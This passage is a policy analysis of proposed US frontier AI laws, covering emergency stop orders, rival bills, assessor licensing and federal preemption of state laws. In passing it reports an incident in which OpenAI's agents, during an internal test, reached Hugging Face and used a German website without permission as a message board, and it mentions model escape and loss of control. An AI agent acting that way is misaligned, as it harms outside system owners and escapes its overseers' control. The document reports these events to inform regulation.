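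Assessors can measure some parts of the problem. For example, if testers made 1,000 independent attempts to get around a model's safeguards and every attempt failed, assessors could be about 95% confident that the true success rate was below 0.3%. But at a rate of 0.3%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Assessors would also need to know how many people wanted to build the weapon, how many had a laboratory, and how likely the model's advice was to determine whether an attempt to build it succeeded. They can't learn the first two from testing the model, and can only partly learn the third.

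Benefits are uncertain too, and much of the evidence about them would come from the developer. The bill doesn't specify whether to compare a new model with no AI or with last year's model. If last year's model already provided most of the benefits, the new model's estimated benefits could be $20 billion under the first comparison but $1 billion under the second, which would reduce the amount of risk the developer could take.

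Assessors could still use the standard to identify obviously poor precautions. They don't need a precise probability to see that a developer with $30 billion in revenue protects its weights poorly. The standard would work worst for close decisions about a very capable model, where two honest assessors' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. Minimum precautions, such as a required level of weight security, would be easier to check than the balance of benefits and risk.

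### How an emergency order would work

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A narrower order could apply only to certain users, or let the developer continue once it had added a particular safeguard. Normally the secretary would first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, and then a final one.

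The developer would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order took effect. If the danger was too urgent for that, the secretary could act at once and explain why in writing. The table shows how such a case could unfold in 2030.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | An assessor concludes that a model's safeguards have failed and that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. |
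| 4 March | This is the assessor's deadline for referring the case to the secretary. |
| 5 March | The secretary serves a provisional order on the developer, and it takes effect immediately. |
| 8 March | The secretary must have sent Congress a copy by now. |
| 15 March | The developer asks for a hearing on the last day allowed. |
| 14 April | The secretary must have held the hearing and made a decision. |
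| 16 April | The secretary makes the full written finding and issues a final order. The developer can now challenge the order in court. |
| 19 April | The provisional order would have expired today, after 45 days. |
| 15 July | The final order expires after 90 days unless the secretary renews it on a new finding. |

At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order and give the developer the information behind it. But the secretary could choose a hearing officer to run the proceedings, and would make the decision. Except for constitutional claims, courts could not review the provisional order until a final order was issued.

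Only the federal district court in Washington could hear the case. It would have to set a schedule within 10 days, and it could overturn a final order that was arbitrary, capricious or unlawful. Judges applying this standard ask whether an agency had a reasonable basis for its decision, not whether they would have made the same one. The order would normally stay in force during the case. A developer could also ask the secretary at any time to lift the order, and the secretary would have 14 days to answer.

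In the example, the developer waits six weeks before it can go to court. Company C, the invented company with $30 billion in annual revenue, would lose about $1.7 billion in sales during that time if the order stopped a product that brought in half of its revenue. The bill provides no compensation for a mistaken order.

A company that defies an order could face a fine of $10 million a day. Company C earns about $82 million a day, so the fine alone might not deter it. The stronger deterrents are a court injunction and up to 10 years in prison for anyone who willfully violates an order or directs someone else to do so.

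An order would also cover modified versions of the stopped model, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. This would prevent a developer from fine-tuning the model slightly and releasing it under another name.

The bill does not make clear how close a disaster must be before the secretary can act. It defines imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a model that poses a material risk of disaster today, even if the disaster itself is likely to be years away. The secretary could then act against almost any model with a serious uncorrected weakness. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require the harm to be near. Fathom's request for earlier powers assumes this narrower reading, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* similarly complains that the bill would let the government see a lot but act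 only on large events.

### Rival answers to who can stop a model

Anthropic has shared a private draft bill with members of Congress. The bill turns the ideas in the company's June framework into legislation, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Other federal agencies could not suspend a model.

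OpenAI's June blueprint has what Khan calls a "procurement gate", a condition on government purchasing. A developer that doesn't meet the condition can lose federal contracts, but the condition doesn't stop it from selling a dangerous model to other customers.

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to stop a model. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it in July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and hopes to pass it before this Congress ends. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to keep a means of shutting down their systems and report covered incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order could cost a company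 $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum.

The Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the attack that prompted much of this legislation. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. In that attack, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from an internal test, using an unreleased model. The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Unless officials treat successive models as one system, a new model would be exempt in its first year on sale, when people know least about it.

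Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. In their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), they promised civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. A later discussion draft goes well beyond emergency powers. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

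The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. That would help a victim such as the owner of the German website, who would otherwise have to prove that OpenAI had been careless.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before every release of an advanced model, with independent organizations doing the assessment. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a broader legislative framework. Any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her framework doesn't define an AI company.

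| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce secretary, with court review after a final order | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk | U.S. House of Representatives |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | On showing a near-term risk from one of three causes | Baker Botts |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | Broadband Breakfast |
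| SAFE AI Act, draft | Commerce secretary | Before release, or in an emergency | Hashim and colleagues |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Before release, by withholding approval | Hashim and colleagues |
| National AI Charter Act, framework | Federal government | Before release of a high-risk system | Broadband Breakfast |

These proposals differ mainly in what happens when officials are slow or unsure. Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays off the market until officials approve it, so an understaffed agency would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer can proceed unless the secretary intervenes, so the same agency would probably let some dangerous models through.

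Requiring approval before release is easier to justify for open-weight models than for closed ones, which a developer can withdraw within hours. None of the proposals appears to limit the requirement to open-weight releases, although doing so would let a small agency concentrate on the releases that can't be undone.

### Does the government have the people and money?

The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, create a licensing system for assessors, define which changes to a model or framework are significant, and open a confidential reporting system. The July bill authorises no money for this work and allows fees only for running the registry.

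The June draft did better, as it would have established CAISI in law and given it $300 million over three years (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). If a technical employee costs $500,000 a year with overheads, $100 million a year would pay for about 200 people. The FRONTIER Act's top tier is for companies that spend an average of more than $3 billion a year on AI, so the agency's annual budget would be about 3% of what the smallest company in that tier spends on AI.

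A staff of 200 might be enough to supervise five companies if outside assessors did most of the testing. The SAFE AI Act would need more government staff. Placing 20 evaluators in each of five companies, for example, would take up half of the 200, leaving 100 for other work such as writing regulations and investigating incidents.

The FRONTIER Act relies on private assessors, so the shortage would be among them instead. Khan found no established system of certified assessors. The White House accord may help because its signatories have agreed to hire auditors, and officials could see which audit firms had done competent work by the time a federal law took effect. But a firm that can check whether a company's controls operate as described may not be able to judge whether a model could help build a pathogen. The bill lets assessors hire specialists for parts of the job but keeps the assessors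 responsible for the result.

If only one firm were suitable to assess the perhaps five very large developers, it could charge what it liked, or it might spread its few experts too thinly. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough assessors and whether they were independent.

### Fees and immunity

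To get a licence, an assessor would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, although AI companies would be its paying customers. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose one, but an assessor with five clients of similar size would lose a fifth of its income. The July bill forbids payment that depends on an auditor's findings, but it leaves the equivalent rules for assessors to the Under Secretary.

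The threat of losing its licence would push an assessor the other way. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the assessor had verified failed to achieve acceptable precautions. The assessor could keep it by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer then failed to make. This would encourage honest warnings, but a cautious assessor might list every weakness it could think of, making the serious ones hard to find.

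Congress could reduce assessors' dependence on developers' fees by having developers pay into a common fund and letting the Under Secretary assign assessors from the licensed firms. Developers could no longer choose an assessor they trusted with their secrets, but they could still object to a particular firm for a good reason.

Assessors would also have broad immunity from lawsuits. If a model they assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. An assessor that deliberately ignored a flaw would owe nothing if that flaw caused a $50 billion blackout in which nobody was hurt.

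The drafters had reason to give assessors some protection, because one catastrophe could bankrupt any of them and insurers would have little basis for pricing the risk. Without immunity, few firms might apply for a licence. But Fathom says assessors should be "accountable for real-world outcomes", and under the July bill they would be accountable mostly through their licences. A cap on damages, perhaps 10 times an assessor's yearly fees, would keep the business insurable and still give assessors a financial reason to be careful.

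### The risk of political misuse

The president can fire the secretary at will, and the secretary could use an emergency order to punish a company the administration disliked, or decline to use one against a company it favoured. The written finding, the hearing, the notice to Congress and the eventual right to sue would make an unjustified order hard to sustain for long. Six weeks might still be enough to damage the developer, and the threat alone could make it concede on an unrelated matter.

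Anthropic's draft offers better protection against such an order. It need not cause long delays, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours when the evidence is strong. The harder problem is that a judge with no technical training would have to assess a secret evaluation in that time. Congress could let the secretary stop a model for a week or two and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The government could still act overnight, and a company would not lose six weeks of business without a hearing before an independent judge.

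The bill would also limit the government's power in ways that current law does not. It makes the emergency order the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A directive like the one that made Anthropic cut off foreign users in June would be unenforceable if officials cited such a risk to justify it. They might avoid this limit by describing the danger as less than catastrophic or by relying on ordinary export policy.

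Failure to act may be the more likely problem under the present administration. In September Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). His commerce secretary could do nothing about an assessor's urgent referral. State attorneys general who had signed up for referrals would learn of it and could publicise or investigate the case, but they could not issue an emergency order. Congress could at least require the secretary to explain any rejection in writing within a few days.

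### Trahan's changes to the bill

Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan's November revision would broaden safety incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. The details depend on the text, which has not been released. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three main proposals and say it contains no binding federal safety standards.

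The July text may not require companies to disclose events such as OpenAI's use of a German website as a message board for its agents, depending on what "loss of control" means. A broader duty to report whenever an agent used somebody else's system without permission would cover that event, along with many trivial ones. Developers could report serious break-ins within 72 hours and send a monthly list of the rest, so that officials could see patterns without reading an urgent report about every minor incident.

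The July text says little about AI systems that do AI research. A large developer's regular reports would cover catastrophic risks from internal use, but the company could describe those risks without disclosing how much of its research its models already do. If those models design and train their successors, the company could advance faster than an assessor who reports every six months can follow, and fewer employees might be in a position to notice a problem.

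Auditors would need metrics for recursive self-improvement, which Khan says do not yet exist. Companies could start by recording how many experiments models ran without a person's approval, what share of the research code models wrote, and how much of that code a person reviewed. A separate bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, aims to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, track self-improvement capabilities as they develop, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

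Under the SAFE AI Act draft, CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how much computing power and other resources they put into frontier development, and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. A limit on resources would be easier to enforce than one on capabilities, because an inspector can check computing logs but would have to choose among many imperfect tests to judge how much a model had improved. Trahan's disclosure rules would give officials some of the figures they need to set either limit.

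## Is one federal rule better than several state rules?

The FRONTIER Act would give federal officials an emergency power that no state has, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI and Congress has not. Supporters of one federal rule therefore have to show that the federal government can do something the states cannot, or that the state laws do some harm.

The two sides of the preemption debate are closer than they appear. A bipartisan council of governors issued recommendations on 22 November (National Governors Association, *Governors Call for AI Action*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the recommendations would leave national and international risks to the federal government and let states govern AI in areas they already oversee. Fiefia, the Utah Republican who opposes broad preemption,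 also thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, Keith reports.

### The case for a federal rule

Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, start from the economic principle that the most local government able to manage a problem should make the rules, as long as its own residents bear the full effects of its decisions. Frontier AI does not meet the last condition. If a $100 million safeguard at a San Francisco laboratory prevented $500 million of expected damage, spread evenly across the country's population, Californians would avoid only about $60 million of it, because they make up about 12% of that population. A legislature that considered only its own residents might reject a safeguard whose national benefits exceed its cost.

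A state with no AI laboratories has an incentive to overregulate. It could demand a $100 million safeguard that prevents only $50 million of damage, because its residents would get a little of the benefit and pay almost none of the cost. Congress represents both the people who would benefit and the people who would pay. States that host developers have the opposite incentive, but the theory is too pessimistic about them, since California eventually passed a frontier law. Still, fear for the state's position in AI contributed to Newsom's veto of the stricter SB 1047.

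Testing for dangerous capabilities is a stronger reason for federal control. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a biological weapon, a tester has to know which steps stop people from building one, and some of that knowledge is secret. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argues that states lack the necessary experts and access to classified systems. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, says outside testing firms lack security clearances too, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill he introduced on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a covered model before release. But no state frontier law directs officials to test models, so the federal government could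 do this testing without displacing any state law.

The shortage of experts also favours one regulator. If only 60 suitable people would work for a government salary, a single agency could have separate teams for biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, while three states with 20 people each would struggle to cover all three subjects. Fu and Phillips-Robins point to the Food and Drug Administration, which employs thousands of scientists, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Few states could match either. But critics blame both agencies for slowing innovation, and Fu and Phillips-Robins warn that a single AI regulator could become a bottleneck.

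Several regulators can also duplicate each other's work. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. There is little duplication in frontier safety so far, because a developer can publish one framework and send nearly the same incident report to each state. Suppose each extra state cost a large developer $1 million a year in lawyers and staff. Ten developers covered by all 50 states would together spend $5 billion over ten years. That would be wasteful, but these companies spend far more than that on AI.

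Some opponents of state regulation object more to who makes the rules than to what they cost. *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, by Frazier and Thierer, accuses legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of imposing their will on everyone else. The complaint has some merit. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. A laboratory trains a model once, so it can't secure it differently for Illinois and Ohio. People in Ohio therefore get the benefits and costs of an Illinois rule without a vote in Illinois.

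Congress has overridden a single state's law before. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a law that replaced it with a much weaker federal standard. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, this kind of intervention is justified when a state's rule is unusual, is a bad rule, and has a real chance of becoming the national standard. The frontier laws that three states adopted in 2025 and 2026 could well become the national standard, but they resemble one another, and OpenAI has praised all three. New York's regulator could still add an unusual requirement.

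Another argument for a federal rule concerns foreign policy. ACT | The App Association, an industry group, says conflicting state laws make it harder for the United States to present a unified position abroad. Lehane wants federal legislation to be the basis for a US-led international framework, an idea that heads of frontier laboratories discussed at a G7 meeting this summer. The Constitution forbids states from making treaties, and a treaty would need domestic law behind it. For example, if the United States and another country agreed to inspect each other's largest training runs, the federal government would need the legal power to make American developers admit the inspectors, though California's reporting deadline would not interfere with the inspections.

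Most of these arguments are good reasons to pass a federal law but weak reasons to remove state laws. Only the complaints about duplicated work and about one state deciding for everyone are arguments against having both.

### The case for state rules

For now, the alternative to state rules is mostly voluntary promises. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast reports. Congress did not then pass safety rules of its own, so a state that waited for it would have had no frontier law. At the panel on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. States don't necessarily consider their own laws ideal, though. In September, 23 of them asked Congress to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026).

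State laws also give Congress something to copy. When a state passes a new kind of rule, it shows that such a rule is politically possible, and after a year or two officials can see how companies respond. Illinois will try yearly audits, which California does not require. If those audits uncover problems that don't appear in California's published frameworks, Congress will have better evidence than it could get from hearings. This benefit shrinks as state laws become more alike.

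State legislatures can often fix their mistakes faster than Congress can. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, which Governor Jared Polis signed with reservations. In August 2025, the legislature held a special session and postponed the law to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, before it took effect, Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to give notice (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Congress, by contrast, has left the federal minimum wage at $7.25 since 2009.

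A legislature that can change its laws quickly can weaken good ones as well as fix bad ones, and which of these Colorado did is a matter of opinion. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new version of Colorado's law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", and the change came while xAI and the US Justice Department were suing over the old version.

A serious violation is also less likely to be ignored by several enforcers than by one. A president can fire the commerce secretary, who would hold the emergency power under the FRONTIER Act, but cannot fire the attorney general of New York. Suppose any one enforcer had a 40% chance of ignoring a serious violation because of politics, lobbying or lack of staff. If three enforcers decided independently, the chance that all three would ignore it would be about 6%. In practice their decisions are connected, because Democrats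 govern all three states with frontier laws and the same companies lobby in each. Under the present laws, only Illinois will have an auditor's report to alert its officials to a violation. The chance that all three would ignore it would therefore be well above 6%, though still below 40%.

A single set of rules can also provide this advantage. When Congress standardised nutrition labels in 1990, it let states enforce the federal requirements but not change them. Congress could do the same for frontier developers. Each developer would then write one safety framework, and any state could sue it.

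Defenders of state laws also say that a developer can obey all of them by following the strictest. This works for incident reports, because a report filed within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. It fails when two rules conflict. At the December panel, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave the example of some online-safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. The frontier laws do not conflict this directly.

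Following the strictest state's law is convenient for developers, but if they all do it, that state is making national policy, which is Frazier and Thierer's point. Whether that is a problem depends on the rule. A three-day reporting deadline set by Illinois harms nobody in Ohio, but a ban on releasing a model could deprive people there of a useful product.

### How big is the patchwork?

Supporters of preemption usually point to the number of AI bills that state legislators introduce. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, spoke in March 2026 of fifty states "going in fifty different directions" and cited 1,200 bills. Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, counts more than 1,100 for 2025. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills, shows the total growing from fewer than 200 in 2023 to more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200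 in 2025. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, puts the 2026 total above 1,500.

Defenders of state regulation count enacted laws because most bills never pass. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, reports that states enacted only 136 of 1,136 AI bills in 2025, and that only 26 of those laws directly regulated AI companies. Other trackers get different totals because they define an AI law differently. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 159 AI laws for 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* looks only at measures that could affect private companies' AI and finds that 20 passed.

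Many of these laws do not concern what a developer may build. Hayden's collection of 276 laws from 2023 to 2025 includes 43 budget items, some of which pay for university courses or wildfire forecasting. The largest group of 2025 bills in the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*, 223 in all, concerned government's own use of AI. Legislators had introduced 188 bills on deepfakes that session by March 2026, according to the Free State Foundation (2026).

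Very few state laws deal with frontier safety. California and New York each enacted one in 2025, together about 1% of Brennen's total for that year, and Illinois added a third in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the same three. Connecticut has adopted a narrower law that protects whistleblowers at frontier companies and requires internal reporting channels (Tam, *United States*).

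| What is counted | Period | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI bills introduced | 2026 | More than 1,500 | Engine |
| AI bills introduced | 2025 | 1,200 | MultiState |
| AI laws enacted | 2025 | 159 | Brennen |
| AI laws enacted | January to June 2026 | 109 | Brennen |
| Laws that directly regulate AI companies | 2025 | 26 | Hayden |
| Laws with safety frameworks and incident reports for frontier developers | To December 2026 | 3 | American Enterprise Institute |

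The patchwork of state laws is a more real problem for other products, such as companion chatbots. States enacted 14 laws on these chatbots in the first half of 2026, and StateScoop's *State chatbot laws could create regulatory patchwork, new report warns* describes researchers' concern that the laws' definitions and requirements differ. Engine worries that a start-up with users in a dozen states would face a dozen sets of duties. These are serious complaints, but a federal law on frontier models would do little to address them. The start-up would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act unless it trained a frontier model, and the bill leaves states free to protect minors, which is the purpose of many chatbot rules.

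### The $600 billion estimate

The best-known figure for the cost of state AI laws comes from the trade group CCIA, which claims that preempting them would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, explains the calculation in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). CCIA lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to the business news site CFO Dive.

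Wagener gets $39 billion of the total from cheaper government contracts. The federal government spends about $126 billion a year on professional services, such as consulting and accounting, or roughly $1.3 trillion over a decade. He uses a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI, a figure from his group's own research, and assumes that preemption would increase adoption by 20%. Multiplying the two gives 3%, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

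That multiplication works only if adoption rises by 20 percentage points. If half of a contractor's staff already use AI, a 20% increase brings the share to 60%, and the productivity gain is 1.5%. The saving would then be about $20 billion, and the government would get all of it only if contractors passed on the whole gain through lower prices.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener uses a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. He adds up the extra output for each year from 2026 and multiplies the total by 17.3%, the share of the economy that the federal government usually collects in taxes.

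One column of Wagener's table shows the government's baseline forecast for the economy, and another, labelled as the economy with preemption, adds Penn Wharton's entire projected gain from AI to that baseline. He therefore attributes all the growth expected from AI to preemption. That would be correct only if, without preemption, AI added nothing to the economy for ten years. The Penn Wharton sentence he quotes is about the effect of AI and doesn't mention state law.

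His own assumption about contracts suggests a much smaller figure. If preemption raised adoption by 20%, and the economic gain rose in proportion, the extra tax would be about $112 billion. Adding the $39 billion would bring the total to roughly $150 billion, a quarter of the headline figure. This estimate still depends on the 20%, for which he offers no evidence.

A version from six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), used the same approach and produced a total less than half as large.

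| Step | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for workers who use AI | 25% | 15% |
| Assumed rise in adoption from preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Saving on federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Forecast of AI's effect on the economy | 0.4 points more growth a year | 1.5% more output by 2035 |
| Share of that effect credited to preemption | All | All |
| Extra tax over ten years | Up to $204 billion | $561 billion |
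| Total | Up to $269 billion | $600 billion |

The total more than doubled because Wagener changed the growth forecast and the way he added it up. Neither calculation depends on the content or number of state AI laws.

Hardly any of this concerns frontier safety. Wagener mentions 131 state laws from 2025, but his source was last updated on 10 July of that year. California did not enact SB 53 until September, and New York followed in December, so the 131 include no frontier safety law of the kind the FRONTIER Act would replace. He describes harm to businesses that have to adapt AI tools to each state's rules, which the frontier laws don't require them to do.

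Crenshaw also cites a Common Sense Institute study, which projected that Colorado's 2024 law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. The Chamber used that law to estimate the cost of comprehensive AI rules nationwide. But the law, which Colorado has since replaced, regulated automated decisions about jobs and housing, so the study also doesn't measure the cost of frontier laws. A useful estimate would take what the large developers spend on complying with the three state laws and subtract what they would have spent on the same work anyway.

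### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI is pursuing uniform rules without Congress by encouraging large states to pass matching laws, which together serve as a national standard until Congress adopts something similar. OpenAI's Lehane calls this "reverse federalism". In *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026), he says that California and other deep blue states were going to regulate anyway, so the company could influence only what kind of rules they chose.

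OpenAI (2025) asked Governor Newsom in August 2025 to lead in aligning state rules with national ones. In its July 2026 statement, OpenAI says the matching laws should contain safety frameworks with published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. Lehane wants states to stop there because he thinks further additions would divert resources from safety. He also argues that states shouldn't make national security decisions for the country.

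The first half of the plan has partly happened. Only California, New York and Illinois have laws built on the same template, and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill in May. New York went further than California by shortening the reporting deadline to 72 hours, and Illinois did so by adding the audit. When states copy each other this way, the standard gets stricter with each new law, which may be better for the public than for OpenAI.

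It is also unclear how much of the agreement OpenAI caused. In July 2025, before the letter to Newsom, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found important overlaps between the California, New York and Michigan bills, and it attributed the shift towards transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. OpenAI was lobbying against SB 53 at the time. Bordelon reports that its lobbyists had substantial input into the California and New York laws, which are generally more permissive than safety advocates wanted. So OpenAI probably made the common template milder, but legislators seem to have been moving towards one without the company's help.

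The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, borrows heavily from state laws. Its sponsors appear to be learning from those laws, since between June and July they replaced California's deadline for incident reports with the shorter one in New York and Illinois.

Success in the states could even make a federal law less likely. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress usually acts when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than a single federal rule. If the states all pass laws that companies can accept, the companies have less reason to seek a federal one. Lehane says he modelled his plan on the technology industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws, and Congress never passed a general privacy law.

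### Car emissions

Vehicle emissions law shows how an exception for one state can work. California set the country's first limits in the early 1960s because of smog over Los Angeles. Car makers at first argued that only California needed rules. When New York, Pennsylvania and other states began to consider their own limits, the industry asked for national standards. Congress authorised federal limits in 1965, and in 1967 it overrode state rules but let California apply for a waiver to set stricter limits.

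In 1977 Congress allowed other states to adopt California's vehicle emission standards, as long as they copied them exactly. More than a dozen have done so. Manufacturers therefore faced at most two sets of rules, while California could still try stricter ones. Federal regulators could follow if those worked, as they did in 2010, when they set greenhouse-gas standards for cars that closely matched California's.

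The arrangement has been much less stable since the dispute moved to greenhouse gases. The federal government refused California a waiver in 2008, granted it in 2009, withdrew part of a later one in 2019 and restored it in 2022. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions that revoked waivers for several of the state's newer car and truck rules, and California sued. A state power that depends on federal permission gives little protection under a president who opposes the rules, when having several enforcers would be most valuable.

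AI developers would also find it harder than car makers did to follow different standards in different states. A car maker could build one version of a car for California and another for the rest of the country. If a state required better protection of model weights during training, an AI developer would have to protect the only copy it was training. Developers would therefore probably follow the stricter standard nationwide, even if no other state adopted it.

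### Data breaches

Data breach laws are a closer match for frontier incident reporting, and Congress never unified them. California passed the first in 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. The law required companies to tell residents when someone had stolen their unencrypted personal information. In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint revealed that criminals had obtained people's records. It first notified about 35,000 Californians, as the law required. After other states protested, it extended the notices to about 145,000 people across the country.

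Other legislatures quickly copied California, and by 2018 all 50 states had a data breach notification law. Congress considered many national bills in that time but passed rules only for particular fields, such as health care. Companies wanted a federal law to replace the state ones, while many consumer advocates and attorneys general feared it would be weaker. People now have the same disagreement about whether a federal AI law should replace state ones.

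State data breach laws differ on what counts as personal information, how soon a company must send notices, and whether it must send them when harm seems unlikely. A company that loses the records of customers in 30 states may need lawyers to compare 30 laws. But people across the country learn about breaches that companies could once have hidden, and large businesses have managed to comply.

Duplicate reports are easier to justify for data breaches than for frontier incidents. Each person whose data is stolen needs a notice, so more notices can help more people. If intruders steal a model's weights, officials learn little more from 50 copies of a report than from one, provided that the office receiving it shares it promptly. A single federal report that states could read would save work without losing information. The breach laws also suggest that waiting for Congress to arrange this would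 be a mistake. ChoicePoint's victims outside California learned of the theft because California had passed a breach law, and 21 years later there is still no general federal one.

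## Should a federal law override stronger state laws?

Someone can want Congress to regulate frontier developers and still want California to be free to go further. At the panel on 1 December, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA both favoured a common national standard. Keith reports that Butler wanted Congress to build on the strongest state protections, while Schruers wanted one set of rules that companies could follow in all 50 states. A federal law could give developers the same duties under either plan, but the two plans differ on whether a state may add to them.

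### Attempts to block state laws without a federal rule

The first big attempt to override state AI laws came in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that put a ten-year moratorium on most of them and imposed no safety duties on developers. Senators tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, and two of them agreed to shorten it to five years, but their deal collapsed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Later that year House Republican leaders tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December after members of both parties objected.

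President Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, as Broadband Breakfast reports.

An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't repeal a state law. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that before this order has any real effect, the Commerce Department has to identify a state law and refer it to the task force, the Justice Department has to sue, and a judge has to block the law. Even to win a temporary block, the government has to meet a demanding standard. Companies have to obey the state law until a judge blocks it.

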